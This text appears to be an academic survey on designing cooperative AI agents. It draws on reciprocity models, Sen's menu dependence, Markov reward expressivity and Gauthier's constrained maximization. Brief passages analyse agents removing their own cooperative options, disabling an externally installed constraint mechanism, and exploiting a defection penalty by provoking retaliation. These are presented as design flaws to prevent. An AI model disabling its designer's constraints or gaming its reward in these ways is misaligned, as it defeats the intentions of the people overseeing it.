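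*On the Nature of Fair Behaviour* (Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, 2003) reports an experiment in which people did respond to the alternatives. According to Sobel, they were more likely to reject 20 when the proposer could have offered an equal split than when only unequal splits were available. Rabin's formula does not capture this difference, because it gives an offer of 20 a kindness of −0.5 whether the alternative was 50 or 80. Segal and Sobel suggest measuring niceness against a fair outcome of the game instead, but someone then has to say which outcome is fair. *A theory of reciprocity* (Falk and Fischbacher, 2005) combines the two kinds of concern, so that people in the model respond to both the outcome and the intention behind it.

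How kind an action is also depends on what the player expected to happen. *A theory of sequential reciprocity* (Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger, 2004) describes a game where player 1 can stop, leaving player 2 with a payoff of 1, or let player 2 choose how the game ends. Letting player 2 choose is kind if player 1 expects player 2 to take the option that gives player 2 a payoff of 2, and unkind if player 1 expects player 2 to take the other option, which leaves player 2 worse off than stopping would have. If player 1 had no alternative, letting player 2 choose is neither kind nor unkind.

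Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger also extend Rabin's theory to games where players move in turn. Rabin's theory allows an odd equilibrium in a Prisoner's Dilemma where player 2 sees player 1's move before choosing. Player 1 cooperates, and player 2 plans to cooperate whatever player 1 does. Player 2 never has to cooperate after a defection, so the theory doesn't rule out this plan. In Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's version, players revise their judgments of kindness after every move, and each choice has to be best given their current judgments. After a defection, player 2 regards player 1 as unkind and defects.

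As with Fehr and Schmidt's guilty partner, even a selfish player 1 will cooperate if player 2 reciprocates strongly enough to copy its move.

Geanakoplos and colleagues mostly studied games in which only the players' initial beliefs affected their payoffs. *Dynamic psychological games* (Battigalli and Dufwenberg, 2008) presents a more general framework without such restrictions.

### An agent that infers its partner's objective

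A machine that reciprocates needs a way to judge its partner from behaviour. The economist David Levine proposed that the weight each person puts on another's payoff is an average of their own altruism and the other's. In the running game, an agent that has an altruism of 0.2 and counts both equally would give a weight of 0.4 to a partner with an altruism of 0.6, and cooperate. It would give a weight of 0.1 to a selfish partner, whose altruism is 0, and defect.

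Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, built an agent with a similar objective, the Bayesian Reciprocator. It maximizes

U_i = R_i + Σ_j B_ij·R_j

where R_i is its own payoff, R_j is the payoff of another agent j, and B_ij is the probability it assigns to j having the same kind of objective. The weight on each agent therefore lies between 0 and 1. The agent starts with a probability of 0.5 and divides the rest equally among the other types it might meet. In the main simulations these are a selfish type and an altruist that values everyone's payoff equally. It then updates by Bayes' rule, comparing what each type would have done.

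Suppose a donor can give up 1 unit of payoff so that its partner gains 3. A Bayesian Reciprocator that assigns a 50 percent probability to its partner also being a Bayesian Reciprocator gives, because 0.5 × 3 is more than 1. An altruist gives too. If agents act by mistake about 1 percent of the time, a partner that refuses at its first opportunity is very probably selfish, and the probability that it is a Bayesian Reciprocator falls to about 2 percent. If the partner gives, that probability rises to only about 66 percent, because an altruist would also have given.

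The agent also has to consider what its partner believed. A partner that refuses to help someone may be reciprocating if that person has just refused to help it. To judge this, the agent would have to model its partner's model of it, and so on without end. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues avoid this regress by assuming that agents who watch the same events know they have all seen them, so the agent can track one shared set of beliefs.

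The Bayesian Reciprocator was tested on games that a program generated at random, with different costs, benefits and numbers of options each time, so that no fixed rule such as "copy the last move" could apply. Ten agents played, and types that earned more tended to spread. When each pair played at least three games, the Bayesian Reciprocator became the most common type. With nine games per pair, it beat the selfish type as long as agents chose the wrong action less than 30 percent of the time. It also did well when agents met only once, if enough others could observe what they did.

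The researchers also entered the Bayesian Reciprocator in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against well-known strategies such as tit-for-tat. Cooperation among those strategies broke down completely once agents made mistakes more than 10 percent of the time. The Bayesian Reciprocator still outcompeted them when the error rate was two to three times as high. Success in such a contest depends partly on which strategies take part. Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (2024) find in *Super-additive cooperation* that what they call ambiguous reciprocity, a class of strategies that models of reciprocity usually leave out, undermines cooperation in repeated interactions.

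The Bayesian Reciprocator gives weight only to agents of its own type, so once it is sure that a partner is an altruist, its weight on that partner falls to 0. In the running game it would then defect, taking 4 and leaving the altruist with 0. To avoid this, a designer could set the weight to the probability that the partner is either a Bayesian Reciprocator or an altruist.

### Misread intentions

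Reciprocity can turn one mistake into repeated retaliation. Suppose two agents play the running game repeatedly using tit-for-tat. If one misreads a cooperative act as a defection, it retaliates, and the two then take turns defecting until another misreading breaks the pattern. In the long run, all four combinations of acts are equally common, and the average payoff falls from 3 to 2. Reducing the error rate does not raise this average, because retaliation then starts less often but lasts longer.

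Forgiveness is the usual remedy. If both agents misread 5 percent of acts but overlook half of the defections they think they see, their average payoff rises to about 2.91. An agent that always defected against such a partner would do worse, averaging about 2.58. But an agent can be too forgiving. Without misreadings, one that overlooks more than two-thirds of defections gives a permanent defector an average payoff above 3.

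The Bayesian Reciprocator forgives a refusal when it has enough evidence that its partner reciprocates. If it is 99 percent sure that its partner is a fellow reciprocator, with the rest divided equally between the other two types, one refusal lowers its belief only to about 66 percent, and it keeps cooperating. The same refusal at a first meeting would end cooperation, as the donor example shows, so the rule is harsh on strangers. It also works only if agents see the same events. When agents met once and misperceived others' actions at least 7.5 percent of the time, the selfish type took over. Mistaken actions did much less damage because everyone saw the same mistake.

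Even an accurate record of behaviour may not reveal the intention behind it. Sobel gives the example of a plumber who may come in the morning or the afternoon. A homeowner who stays in for half the day gets 10 if the plumber comes during that half and 0 otherwise, while one who stays in all day gets 7. The plumber gets 10 if someone is in. If each time is equally likely, a selfish homeowner waits all day, since 7 is better than an average of 5. A homeowner who takes the uncertainty as deliberate rudeness, and gives the plumber's payoff a weight of −0.5, waits for only half the day, because that is worth 2.5, compared with 2 for waiting all day. But the uncertainty may not be deliberate, since perhaps some plumbers prefer mornings and others afternoons.

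Designers face a similar problem when they check what an agent values. In the running game, an agent with a weight of 0.4 towards cooperators behaves the same as one with a weight of 4. The difference would appear only in other games, where the second agent might give up 3 to bring its partner 1. Sobel adds that many combinations of payoffs and weights lead to the same behaviour in games, so an observer also needs to see choices the agent makes outside games.

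### Spite and a floor of zero

Negative weights create equilibria in which agents harm themselves to hurt each other. In another of Sobel's examples, two people want to go out together, but one prefers a boxing match and the other the opera. If they go to the same event, the one who prefers it gets 2 and the other gets 1. If they go to different events, both get 0. Suppose each puts a weight of 0.8 on the other's payoff when they expect to meet and −0.8 when they expect not to. If both expect to go alone to their own favourite event, each blames the other, so both weights are −0.8. A person who switched to the other's event would get 1 and the other would get 2, for a score of 1 − 0.8 × 2 = −0.6. Staying apart scores 0, so neither switches.

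A designer can remove this equilibrium by never letting the weight fall below zero. At a weight of 0, giving in scores 1, so both agents prefer it. A floor also limits the harm from a misread intention. An agent with a weight of −0.5 will give up 1 to reduce its partner's payoff by more than 2, even if the partner did nothing wrong. An agent with a weight of 0 only stops making sacrifices for its partner. The Bayesian Reciprocator has this floor, although Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest that future versions could model costly punishment by reversing the sign of the other agent's payoff.

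A floor doesn't remove mutual defection in the running game, because mutual defection is already an equilibrium there at a weight of 0. It also takes away the useful threat of refusing low offers. In an ultimatum game where refusal leaves both players with nothing, a responder whose weight is zero or higher accepts any positive offer, so a proposer who knows this can keep nearly everything. A responder with a weight of −0.25 refuses any offer below 20 percent, so a selfish proposer has to offer at least that much. The owner of a bargaining agent might therefore want it to be capable of some spite. A safer way to get the same protection is to keep the floor and forbid the agent to accept less than a set share.

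## Whether context can be written into a utility function

A reciprocating agent's concern for others depends on how they behave. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, Sen (1997) argues that people often care about other parts of the context too, such as which options were available and who made the choice. He argues that a theory of maximizing behaviour can include these concerns if it drops some of its usual assumptions about consistency between choices.

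### The last apple

In one of Sen's examples, dinner guests pass a fruit basket around the table. If it holds only one apple (y), a polite guest takes nothing (x), to avoid taking the last one. If it also holds a second apple (z), the guest takes y. The guest therefore chooses x from {x, y} but y from {x, y, z}.

These choices appear to violate contraction consistency, which Sen calls property α. It requires that if an agent chooses y from a large menu, it also chooses y from any smaller menu that still contains y. Baccelli and Mongin (2021) explain in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* that any agent that picks the best option according to a fixed ranking must satisfy this condition. The guest's first choice puts x above y, and the second puts y at least as high as x. No utility function that gives each option a fixed number can produce both choices.

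Sen calls this menu dependence. Choices can also depend on who is choosing. A guest at a garden party may be delighted if the host leads them to the most comfortable chair, but would not rush to take it themselves. Sen therefore distinguishes culmination outcomes, which include only the final result, from comprehensive outcomes, which also include how it came about. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, payoffs of 4 and 0 are a culmination outcome. The comprehensive outcome might add that the agent chose to defect when it could have cooperated, or that a fault forced it to defect.

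Sometimes a menu matters only because of what the chooser learns from it. In another of Sen's examples, someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would decline if the acquaintance offered a choice of tea or cocaine. In the economist Walter Bossert's treatment of this case, as Baccelli and Mongin describe it, going for tea has two possible outcomes, tea at a house where people use cocaine and tea at a house where they don't, and the person learns from the longer menu which to expect. An AI agent that stopped working with a partner after the partner proposed fixing prices could be reasoning in the same way. It would need only beliefs about its partner, and would not have to value cooperation for its own sake. The dinner guest learns nothing of this kind from the second apple, so a designer who wants an agent to behave like the guest has to change the agent's objective.

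### Putting the context into the outcome

Defenders of utility theory reply that Sen's example describes the guest's options too coarsely. Their argument has five steps:

1. A rational agent ranks outcomes and chooses the best one available.
2. The description of an outcome has to include everything about it that the agent cares about.
3. The guest cares whether an apple is the last one.
4. Taking the last apple and taking one of two apples are therefore different outcomes, even if the apple is the same.
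5. The guest can rank one of two apples above nothing, and nothing above the last apple. Both choices follow from this ranking.

Utilities of 2, 1 and 0 would represent the guest's preferences, so ordinary utility theory applies again. The same method works in the running game. Suppose an agent's partner cooperates, and the designer subtracts 1.5 from the agent's score if it defects when it could have cooperated. Cooperating then scores 3, defecting by choice scores 2.5, and defecting because no other move is available scores 4.

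Baccelli and Mongin accept that this removes the contradiction, but they think it achieves little. After the redescription, the guest's two menus have no apple in common, so contraction consistency no longer applies to the guest's choices and does nothing to explain them.

### What redescription allows

If a designer or theorist can redescribe outcomes without limit, utility theory rules out no pattern of choices. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, prove this by labelling every option with the menu it comes from. Each labelled option then appears in only one menu, so any pattern of choices fits some ranking. An agent that cooperated when it had an even number of options and defected when it had an odd number would count as a perfect utility maximizer.

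The philosopher John Broome illustrates the problem with a man called Maurice, whose case *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) examines in detail. Maurice prefers staying home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying home, so his preferences form a cycle. He explains that staying home looks cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering, so home is really two outcomes. Counting them separately removes the cycle and gives the ranking, from best to worst, of home instead of Rome, Rome, mountaineering, and home instead of mountaineering.

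Broome answers that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Alternatively, Maurice may distinguish them, but must be indifferent between them unless the difference justifies a preference. Either rule gives the theory some content again, but requires someone to judge which preferences are justified. Followers of Hume cannot accept this requirement, because they hold that any consistent set of preferences is rational.

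Another philosopher, James Dreier, objects that a difference might justify a preference without being the agent's actual reason. A guest who leaves the last apple may simply dislike apples that have sat alone in a basket. Baccelli and Mongin think the agent's actual preferences are the better guide, but point out that they are often hard to discover.

A designer is in a better position than a theorist interpreting someone else's choices, because the designer decides which differences the objective will include. The designer can use Broome's rule as a working standard without settling what rationality requires. For example, an agent has good reason to treat defection differently if its partner has already defected, but not because the number of options on the menu has changed. The philosopher Schwarz would likewise keep the simple rule of maximizing expected utility and put constraints on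 the utility function.

Redescription also requires preferences between outcomes that nobody could offer together. In the new ranking, Maurice prefers "home instead of Rome" to mountaineering. But Maurice can never face this choice, because when mountaineering is the alternative, staying home counts as "home instead of mountaineering". Dreier proposes asking Maurice about it anyway, to test whether there is a real reason for the circular choices.

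Mamou replies with the example of Mauricette, who makes the same three choices for a different reason. She loves both skiing and Rome, but gets homesick in Rome if she could have stayed home. Her homesickness explains why her choices form a circle, but it gives us no reason to think she prefers staying home when she could have gone to Rome over mountaineering. Mauricette could therefore fail Dreier's test even though her choices make sense.

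These comparisons matter to a designer because an agent can sometimes choose its menu in advance. In the example above, cooperating scored 3 and defecting with no alternative scored 4. No single menu contains both outcomes. But if the agent can first disable its own ability to cooperate, and its partner will still cooperate, it gains 1 by doing so. It would therefore accept a loss of up to 1 to remove the option its designer wanted it to take. The designer could extend the penalty to agents that remove their own options, but the objective would then have to depend on how the menu came about.

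Redescription can also fail when someone applies it consistently. In the economist Allais's puzzle, an agent prefers a guaranteed 100 million francs to a gamble with a 10 percent chance of 500 million, an 89 percent chance of 100 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. It also prefers a 10 percent chance of 500 million to an 11 percent chance of 100 million. No expected utility formula over amounts of money allows both preferences. A common defence is to relabel the outcome "nothing" in the first gamble as "nothing, with regret", because the agent gave up a guaranteed 100 million.

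Baccelli and Mongin point out that the agent would also have other regrets, for instance if it took the certain 100 million when the gamble would have paid 500 million. They imagine a single draw from 100 numbered balls that settles all the gambles, and compute every regret by the same rule. Both choices then involve the same regrets, so regret cannot explain why the agent treats them differently. A designer who adds a term for betrayal or guilt should likewise apply it in every case where the reason for it holds, then check whether the agent still makes the intended choices.

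### Reasons in place of labels

Dietrich and List avoid unlimited relabelling by describing options through their properties. Their account of an agent specifies which properties the agent cares about in each context and how it ranks bundles of those properties. Some properties, such as a fruit's size, belong to the option itself. Others, such as whether the basket contains any chocolate-covered fruit, belong to the context. Relational properties, such as being the last apple, depend on both.

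One of their characters, Polite Pauline, thinks it impolite to take the last fruit of its kind. Pauline ranks any polite choice above any impolite one, and then larger fruit above smaller. If a basket holds two small apples and one big banana, Pauline takes a small apple. The same ranking covers baskets Pauline has never seen, which a list of labelled outcomes cannot do.

In the running game, a designer might use two properties, the agent's own payoff and whether the act betrays a partner that has already cooperated:

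| | Partner has cooperated | Partner has defected |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, no betrayal | 0, no betrayal |
| Defect | 4, betrayal | 1, no betrayal |

An agent that puts avoiding betrayal first and payoff second cooperates with the cooperator and defects against the defector. The same ranking applies to games with different payoffs and different names for the actions. But because avoiding betrayal always comes first, the agent would give up a payoff of 300 to avoid a betrayal that lowered its partner's payoff by 0.01. A designer can prevent this by letting a large enough payoff outweigh a betrayal, for example by using a fixed penalty for betrayal.

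The choice of relational property matters because some properties would let anyone who can add options to the menu make the agent defect. Sen also describes a guest who always takes the second-largest piece of cake, never the largest. An agent could follow a similar rule and never choose the most selfish act available. With the two acts of the running game, it would cooperate with a cooperator. If someone added a third act that gave the agent 5 and its partner −4, defecting would no longer be the most selfish act, and the agent would defect. A rule against betraying cooperators does not have this weakness, because extra options do not change whether an act is a betrayal.

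Dietrich and List distinguish agents like Pauline, who always care about the same relational property, from agents that care about different properties in different contexts. Weak-willed William is as polite as Pauline unless there is chocolate in the basket, when the smell makes him forget about politeness and take the biggest fruit. A designer would usually want an agent like Pauline, which keeps the same values even when its behaviour changes with the situation.

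It is hard to tell from behaviour which kind of agent one has. The language models that Backmann and colleagues tested cooperated more when the game had a moral setting. They might always have cared about the people in those settings, or the wording might have drawn their attention to something they otherwise ignored. Schwarz gives a simple example of the problem. If coffee comes in red cups and tea in blue ones, someone who prefers the taste of coffee makes the same choice as someone who prefers red cups.

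Dietrich and List acknowledge that several explanations can fit the same choices, and suggest looking at other evidence or preferring the simpler explanation. A designer can also run tests in which the explanations predict different choices, for example by serving the tea in the red cups. When Tennant and colleagues swapped the meanings of "action1" and "action2", they found that their models had partly learned to favour a label.

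### Players who were never in a Prisoner's Dilemma

The game theorist Ken Binmore objects to explaining cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma by a taste for cooperating. In *Playing Fair* (1994) and elsewhere, he argues that a payoff in game theory already includes everything that matters to a player, since theorists derive it from what the player would choose. If a player would rather cooperate with a cooperator, then cooperating must have the higher payoff in that case. But defecting always has the higher payoff in a Prisoner's Dilemma, so this player is playing a different game.

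Binmore is right about the payoffs that guide an agent's choices. A large enough bonus for cooperating changes those payoffs so that the agents are no longer in a Prisoner's Dilemma. If only mutual cooperation earns the bonus, for example, they are in an assurance game. Adding the bonus therefore doesn't show that it is rational to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

A designer does not need to show this. An AI agent's objective is separate from its material payoff, so the material game remains a Prisoner's Dilemma whatever the designer adds to the objective. The designer chooses which game the agents play, given the payoffs the environment supplies.

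The separation also helps answer the objection that redescribing outcomes can make a utility function fit any behavior. An economist who infers utilities from choices can always relabel the outcomes afterwards, but a designer writes the objective first, so its predictions can fail. For example, the size of a bonus for mutual cooperation determines how confident an agent must be that its partner will cooperate before it does so itself. If a trained agent follows a different threshold, it has not learned to maximize that objective.

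This reply is weaker for a language model that cooperates when its prompt includes the payoff table. The table gives only material payoffs, and nobody has fully specified the model's objective. The model may value something the table leaves out, in which case Binmore would say it is playing another game, or it may have misunderstood the game.

Binmore's objection does not rule out an agent that sometimes cooperates even though defecting would maximize its objective. Sen calls this commitment, and a designer would have to write it as a constraint on the agent's choices.

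### Rewards that need a memory

Reinforcement learning usually assumes a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state and action. Such a reward can handle Sen's guest, because the state can list what is in the basket. It has difficulty when the relevant context lies in the past.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers three ways to specify a task: as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories (sequences of states and actions). It proves that each way can specify tasks that no Markov reward can express.

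For example, an agent works a morning and an afternoon shift, and in each it either cleans the river or picks apples. Its fair share is one shift of cleaning, and either shift will do. If the state records only the time of day, the agent's total is a morning reward plus an afternoon reward. The totals for the two fair schedules then add up to the same amount as the totals for cleaning twice and picking twice, since both sums contain each of the four possible rewards once. The two fair schedules therefore can't both earn more than the other two. The designer can solve this by including in the afternoon state whether the agent cleaned in the morning.

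*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin et al., 2023) shows when a Markov reward can represent preferences over histories. The preferences must satisfy the usual axioms of expected utility and one further condition about time. Roughly, how much better one continuation is than another cannot depend on what happened just before, apart from discounting. A rule such as "do not defect first" violates this condition, because defecting breaks the rule if the partner has always cooperated, but not if the partner defected earlier.

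Suppose two agents play the running game for ten rounds and the designer wants to penalize an agent for defecting first. Remembering the previous round is not enough. If the partner defects in round 1 and both cooperate in round 2, an agent that defects in round 3 is not the first to do so. Yet round 2 looks exactly like a round in a game where nobody has defected. Storing the whole history would work, but ten rounds have 4¹⁰ possible histories, over a million. Two or three remembered values are enough, depending on exactly what the designer penalizes:

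| What the agent pays for | What the state must record | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The first defection only | Whether anyone has defected | After paying once, the agent can defect freely |
| Every defection against a partner that has not defected before | Whether the partner has defected | The agent can provoke a retaliation and then defect freely |
| Every defection, unless the partner defected first | Whether nobody, the agent or the partner defected first | After one mistake, the agent may let its partner exploit it |

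Under the rule in the top row, an agent whose partner always cooperates gains 1 in every round it defects but is penalized only once. The penalty therefore has to exceed 10 to deter defection, although a penalty just above 1 would be enough in a single-round game.

Suppose the penalty is 1.5, the rule is the one in the middle row, and the partner retaliates once and then cooperates for good. An agent that always cooperates scores 30. An agent that defects in round 1 scores 2.5 in that round and 0 in round 2, when it cooperates while its partner retaliates. It can then defect in each of the last eight rounds without penalty, scoring 4 each time, for a total of 34.5.

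The rule in the bottom row prevents this trick, but it is harsh on an agent that defects once by accident. If its partner responds by defecting for the rest of the game, the agent scores 0 in each round by cooperating and −0.5 by defecting, so it keeps cooperating. The designer could cancel the penalty once the agent has accepted a retaliation, though this would take a little more memory.

A long memory also preserves errors. If an agent misreads 5 percent of its partner's acts, it has a 40 percent chance of seeing at least one false defection in ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. Under the rules in the lower two rows, it may then believe for the rest of the game that it is free to defect.

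A designer can score the whole trajectory once the game is over instead of adding to the state. A program could read the record of all ten rounds and subtract 1.5 for each breach. The agent still has to remember enough to follow the rule, which is easier for a language model that has the transcript in its input. But a single score for ten decisions gives the agent less information about which were wrong, so learning is likely to take longer.

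A designer who scores trajectories must still decide what an outcome includes. Suppose two partners want the last apple and the designer wants the agent to toss a fair coin between them. If the score depends only on who gets the apple, tossing the coin has an expected score equal to the average of the two possible scores, which is never better than giving the apple to whichever partner yields the higher score. The trajectory has to include the toss, so that winning the apple in a fair draw is a different outcome from being given it. The program that computes the score must then check that the coin was fair, or the agent could earn the same score with a biased one.

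## Constraints on choice: Gauthier's constrained maximizer

Welfare weights, bonuses and context-dependent utilities all change what an agent wants. A designer can instead leave the agent's objective unchanged and rule out some acts that would raise it. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier argued that even a purely self-interested agent has reason to accept such a constraint, and he built a theory of morality on this argument.

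### Choosing a disposition

Gauthier (1983), in *The Incompleat Egoist*, argues that maximizing works for parametric choices, but that in strategic ones it can leave agents further from their own goals than if they had not maximized. Suppose Jane wants to go to a party only if Brian stays away, and Brian will go unless his father needs him to deliver pizza. Jane's choice is parametric because her decision doesn't affect what Brian does, so she can estimate the odds and do whatever is best for her. If Brian instead wants to go only if Jane does, the choice is strategic, and each has to guess what the other expects.

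In *Morals by Agreement*, each agent therefore begins with a parametric choice about itself, namely how it will make its later choices. The argument runs as follows:

1. A rational agent tries to get as much utility as it can, whatever it happens to care about.
2. Straightforward maximizers always pick the act with the highest expected utility for themselves. In a Prisoner's Dilemma they both defect, and each does worse than if both had cooperated.
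3. An agent can choose the disposition from which it will make its later choices.
4. One option is to become a constrained maximizer, which cooperates with those it expects to cooperate, even when defecting would pay more.
5. Other agents can partly tell who has this disposition, and constrained maximizers cooperate only with partners who seem to have it.
6. A constrained maximizer can therefore expect more utility than a straightforward one, so it is rational to become one.
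7. If it is rational to adopt a disposition, it is rational to act on it, even when the act itself does not maximize utility.
8. It is therefore rational for two constrained maximizers to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

The agents also need to know which outcome to aim for. Gauthier's rule, minimax relative concession, first finds the most each agent could gain over mutual defection without leaving the other worse off than under mutual defection. It then picks the outcome that minimizes the largest share of that gain any agent has to give up. In the running game, an agent could get at most 11/3, a gain of 8/3, by defecting two-thirds of the time against a partner that always cooperates. Mutual cooperation gives each agent a gain of 2, so each concedes a quarter of its maximum gain. Under any other outcome, at least one agent would concede more. The economist Robert Sugden reads Gauthier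 as an early team reasoner because each agent does its part in a joint plan.

### When constraint pays

Gauthier at first assumed that agents could see one another's dispositions perfectly. According to Uzan-Milofsky (2006), in *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory*, Gauthier weakened this assumption after a comment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. In Gauthier's book, agents are only translucent, so others can often identify their dispositions but are sometimes wrong.

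To work out when constraint pays, put the payoffs on a scale where exploiting a partner is worth 1 and being exploited is worth 0. Mutual cooperation is worth u′ and mutual defection u″. Let r be the share of constrained maximizers in the population. When two of them meet, they recognize each other and cooperate with probability p. When a constrained maximizer meets a straightforward one, the straightforward one exploits it with probability q. In all other cases both agents defect. The expected utilities are then:

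- constrained maximizer: u″ + rp(u′ − u″) − (1 − r)qu″
- straightforward maximizer: u″ + rq(1 − u″)

The constrained maximizer does better if

p/q > (1 − u″)/(u′ − u″) + (1 − r)u″/[r(u′ − u″)]

The first term on the right compares the gain from exploiting someone with the gain from cooperating. The second reflects the risk of being exploited, which grows as constrained maximizers become rarer.

Dividing the payoffs of the running game by 4 gives u′ = 3/4 and u″ = 1/4, and the condition simplifies to p/q > 1 + 1/(2r):

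| Share of constrained maximizers (r) | p/q must exceed |
|---|---|
| Nearly everyone | 1.5 |
| 1/2 | 2 |
| 1/10 | 6 |
| 1/100 | 51 |

Suppose p is 0.8 and q is 0.3. In the game's original payoffs, if half the population is constrained, a constrained maximizer expects 1.65 and a straightforward one 1.45. If only a tenth is constrained, the constrained maximizer expects 0.89 and the straightforward one 1.09, so the constrained maximizer would do better to defect against everyone and get at least 1.

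With these values, constraint has the higher expected payoff only if more than 30 percent of the population has already adopted it. The choice between dispositions is therefore an assurance game. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, argues that Gauthier's reasoning works only for a single agent joining a population of simple rule-followers. If everyone is choosing a disposition at once, nobody can take r as given. This is less of a problem for a company that deploys thousands of copies of an agent, because it largely decides r itself.

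The argument also assumes that constrained maximizers can exclude everyone else from the benefits of cooperation. Uzan-Milofsky gives the example of athletes who agree not to take steroids. A runner who suspects one rival of cheating cannot run clean against the honest competitors and doped against that rival, so a single suspect may end the agreement. Cleanup has the same structure, because an agent that cleans the river helps every agent that picks apples, including those that never clean.

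### Mechanism or preference

MacIntosh (1989), in *Two Gauthiers?*, finds only two things that a disposition to cooperate could be. It might be a mechanism, such as a compulsion or a fixed habit, that makes the agent cooperate regardless of what it wants at the time. Or it might be a new preference for cooperating with like-minded agents, strong enough to outweigh the gain from defecting.

MacIntosh argues that if the disposition is a mechanism, cooperating is not a rational act. Suppose an agent's partner has seen its disposition and has already cooperated. Before the partner chose, the disposition raised the agent's prospects from 1 to 3. Now it only makes the agent accept 3 when it could have 4. If a rational agent adopts whichever disposition benefits it most, at this point it should become a straightforward maximizer and defect. A partner who foresees this will not cooperate. The agent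 could reassure its partner by making the disposition irrevocable, but it would then cooperate only because it could not do otherwise.

If the disposition to cooperate is a preference, cooperating is rational, but nothing constrains the agent because it is doing what it most wants. Gauthier would have objected to this reading, since he wrote that constrained maximization is "not straightforward maximization in its most effective disguise".

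A designer does not need the agent's cooperation to count as rational, and can install an irrevocable mechanism from outside to block defection. But the agent's objective still scores 4 for defecting and 3 for cooperating, so the agent would gain by disabling the mechanism or finding a form of defection that it does not block. An agent with the new preference would lower its score by defecting. Only the preference gives cooperation final value, because an agent with a mechanism places no value on cooperating at all.

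### Choosing one's own preferences

MacIntosh argues in *Preference's Progress* (1991) that Gauthier should have relied on revising preferences rather than constraining choice. An agent about to enter a Prisoner's Dilemma first asks which preferences would be best to have, judged by its current ones. It adopts those and then chooses the act that best satisfies them, so it maximizes at both steps. For MacIntosh, it is rational to keep a set of preferences only if having a different set would not better satisfy the original one.

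An agent that judges new preferences by its old ones can't succeed merely by adopting a preference it could always satisfy, such as a passion for defecting. MacIntosh argues that a prisoner who wants a short sentence has reason to change his preferences only if the change is likely to shorten his sentence.

Several promising changes fail this test. *Co-operative Solutions to the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1991) examines two kinds of preferences that Sen had proposed. An agent with assurance preferences likes mutual cooperation best, then exploiting its partner, then mutual defection, and likes being exploited least. An agent with other-regarding preferences would rather cooperate whatever its partner does. MacIntosh considers several ways of using them:

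| Change | Why it fails |
|---|---|
| Adopt other-regarding preferences | A selfish partner can exploit the agent, and a partner with other-regarding preferences would have cooperated anyway |
| Keep the old preferences, but act as if other-regarding towards partners who do the same | Once the partner has chosen, the agent does better by giving up the pretence |
| Keep the old preferences, but add a stronger preference for other-regarding choices | The agent now ranks mutual cooperation both first and sixth |
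| Adopt assurance preferences | If the choices are secret, neither agent may have enough reason to cooperate |

To illustrate the problem with assurance preferences, MacIntosh gives the four outcomes utilities of 40, 30, 20 and 10. An agent that thinks its partner is equally likely to cooperate or defect then expects a utility of 25 whether it cooperates or defects.

He recommends the following preferences, from strongest to weakest:

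1. to defect against anyone who has defected or probably will, and against anyone who always cooperates or always defects;
2. to reach mutual cooperation;
3. to cooperate with partners who choose as if their own two strongest preferences were the two above, unless they are likely to defect;
4. to exploit such partners;
5. to be exploited.

The list is complicated because a simpler preference would be circular. If each agent prefers to cooperate only with those who prefer to cooperate with it, neither has a definite preference until the other does. MacIntosh's third preference avoids this because it depends only on a partner's two strongest preferences, and neither of those refers to the third. Two agents with these preferences can recognize each other and cooperate even in secret, since cooperating satisfies the third preference and defecting satisfies only the fourth.

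The definition is no longer circular, but the agents' expectations still can be. If each believes the other will probably defect, the strongest preference makes both defect, which proves both beliefs correct. MacIntosh's preferences improve on assurance preferences mainly because two agents with no particular reason to suspect each other will cooperate.

A designer might also object to the strongest preference because it makes the agent exploit anyone who always cooperates. MacIntosh includes this clause because the agent's original preferences favour a payoff of 4 over one of 3. A designer does not have to satisfy those preferences and can leave the clause out.

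### Resolute choice

The philosopher Edward McClennen tried to explain how an agent could cooperate rationally without a mechanism or a new preference. In his account, a resolute agent chooses the plan that is best for it at the outset, then follows that plan even if it would later gain by deviating.

David Hume's story of two farmers, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, shows what this can achieve. One farmer's corn is ripe today, the neighbour's will be ripe tomorrow, and each needs the other's help. With the running game's payoffs, the first farmer, whose corn will already be in, gains 1 by staying at home tomorrow. The neighbour foresees this and refuses to help today, so both get 1. If the first farmer is resolute and the neighbour knows it, they help each other and both get 3.

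MacIntosh asks why the farmer should keep to the plan while still preferring, all things considered, to stay at home. A defender of resolute choice can reply that farmers who reconsider end up with a payoff of 1. That is a good reason to be a resolute farmer, but it doesn't answer MacIntosh's question, which is about what to do once the corn is harvested. Gauthier came to side with McClennen. According to Uzan-Milofsky, from 1993 he stopped defending the details of his book and rebuilt his theory around resoluteness. He also decided that a theory of cooperation should start from an assurance game, where plans and trust matter, instead of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

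Whether an agent is resolute depends partly on when it plans. An agent that recalculates the best act at every step will behave like Hume's farmer. One that commits to a whole policy before its partner moves can help tomorrow, provided the partner can see the policy.

### Danielson's programs

The philosopher Peter Danielson treated constrained maximization as a design problem. His agents are computer programs that can read and run one another before they move, as in the program games described earlier, so each agent's disposition is a rule in its code.

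Some rules do not work together. If one program tries to copy its opponent's move and the other tries to do the opposite, they may simulate each other forever and never move. Constrained maximization, in this setting, is the rule "cooperate if the other would cooperate if I did". Taken literally, it does not determine what two constrained maximizers do when they meet, but Danielson managed to write an approximate version that cooperates with itself. He preferred a stricter rule, reciprocal cooperation, which also requires that the opponent would defect if the agent did. With the payoffs of the running game, the two programs earn:

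| | Against one that always cooperates | Against one that always defects | Against either program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained maximizer | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Reciprocal cooperator | 4 | 1 | 3 |

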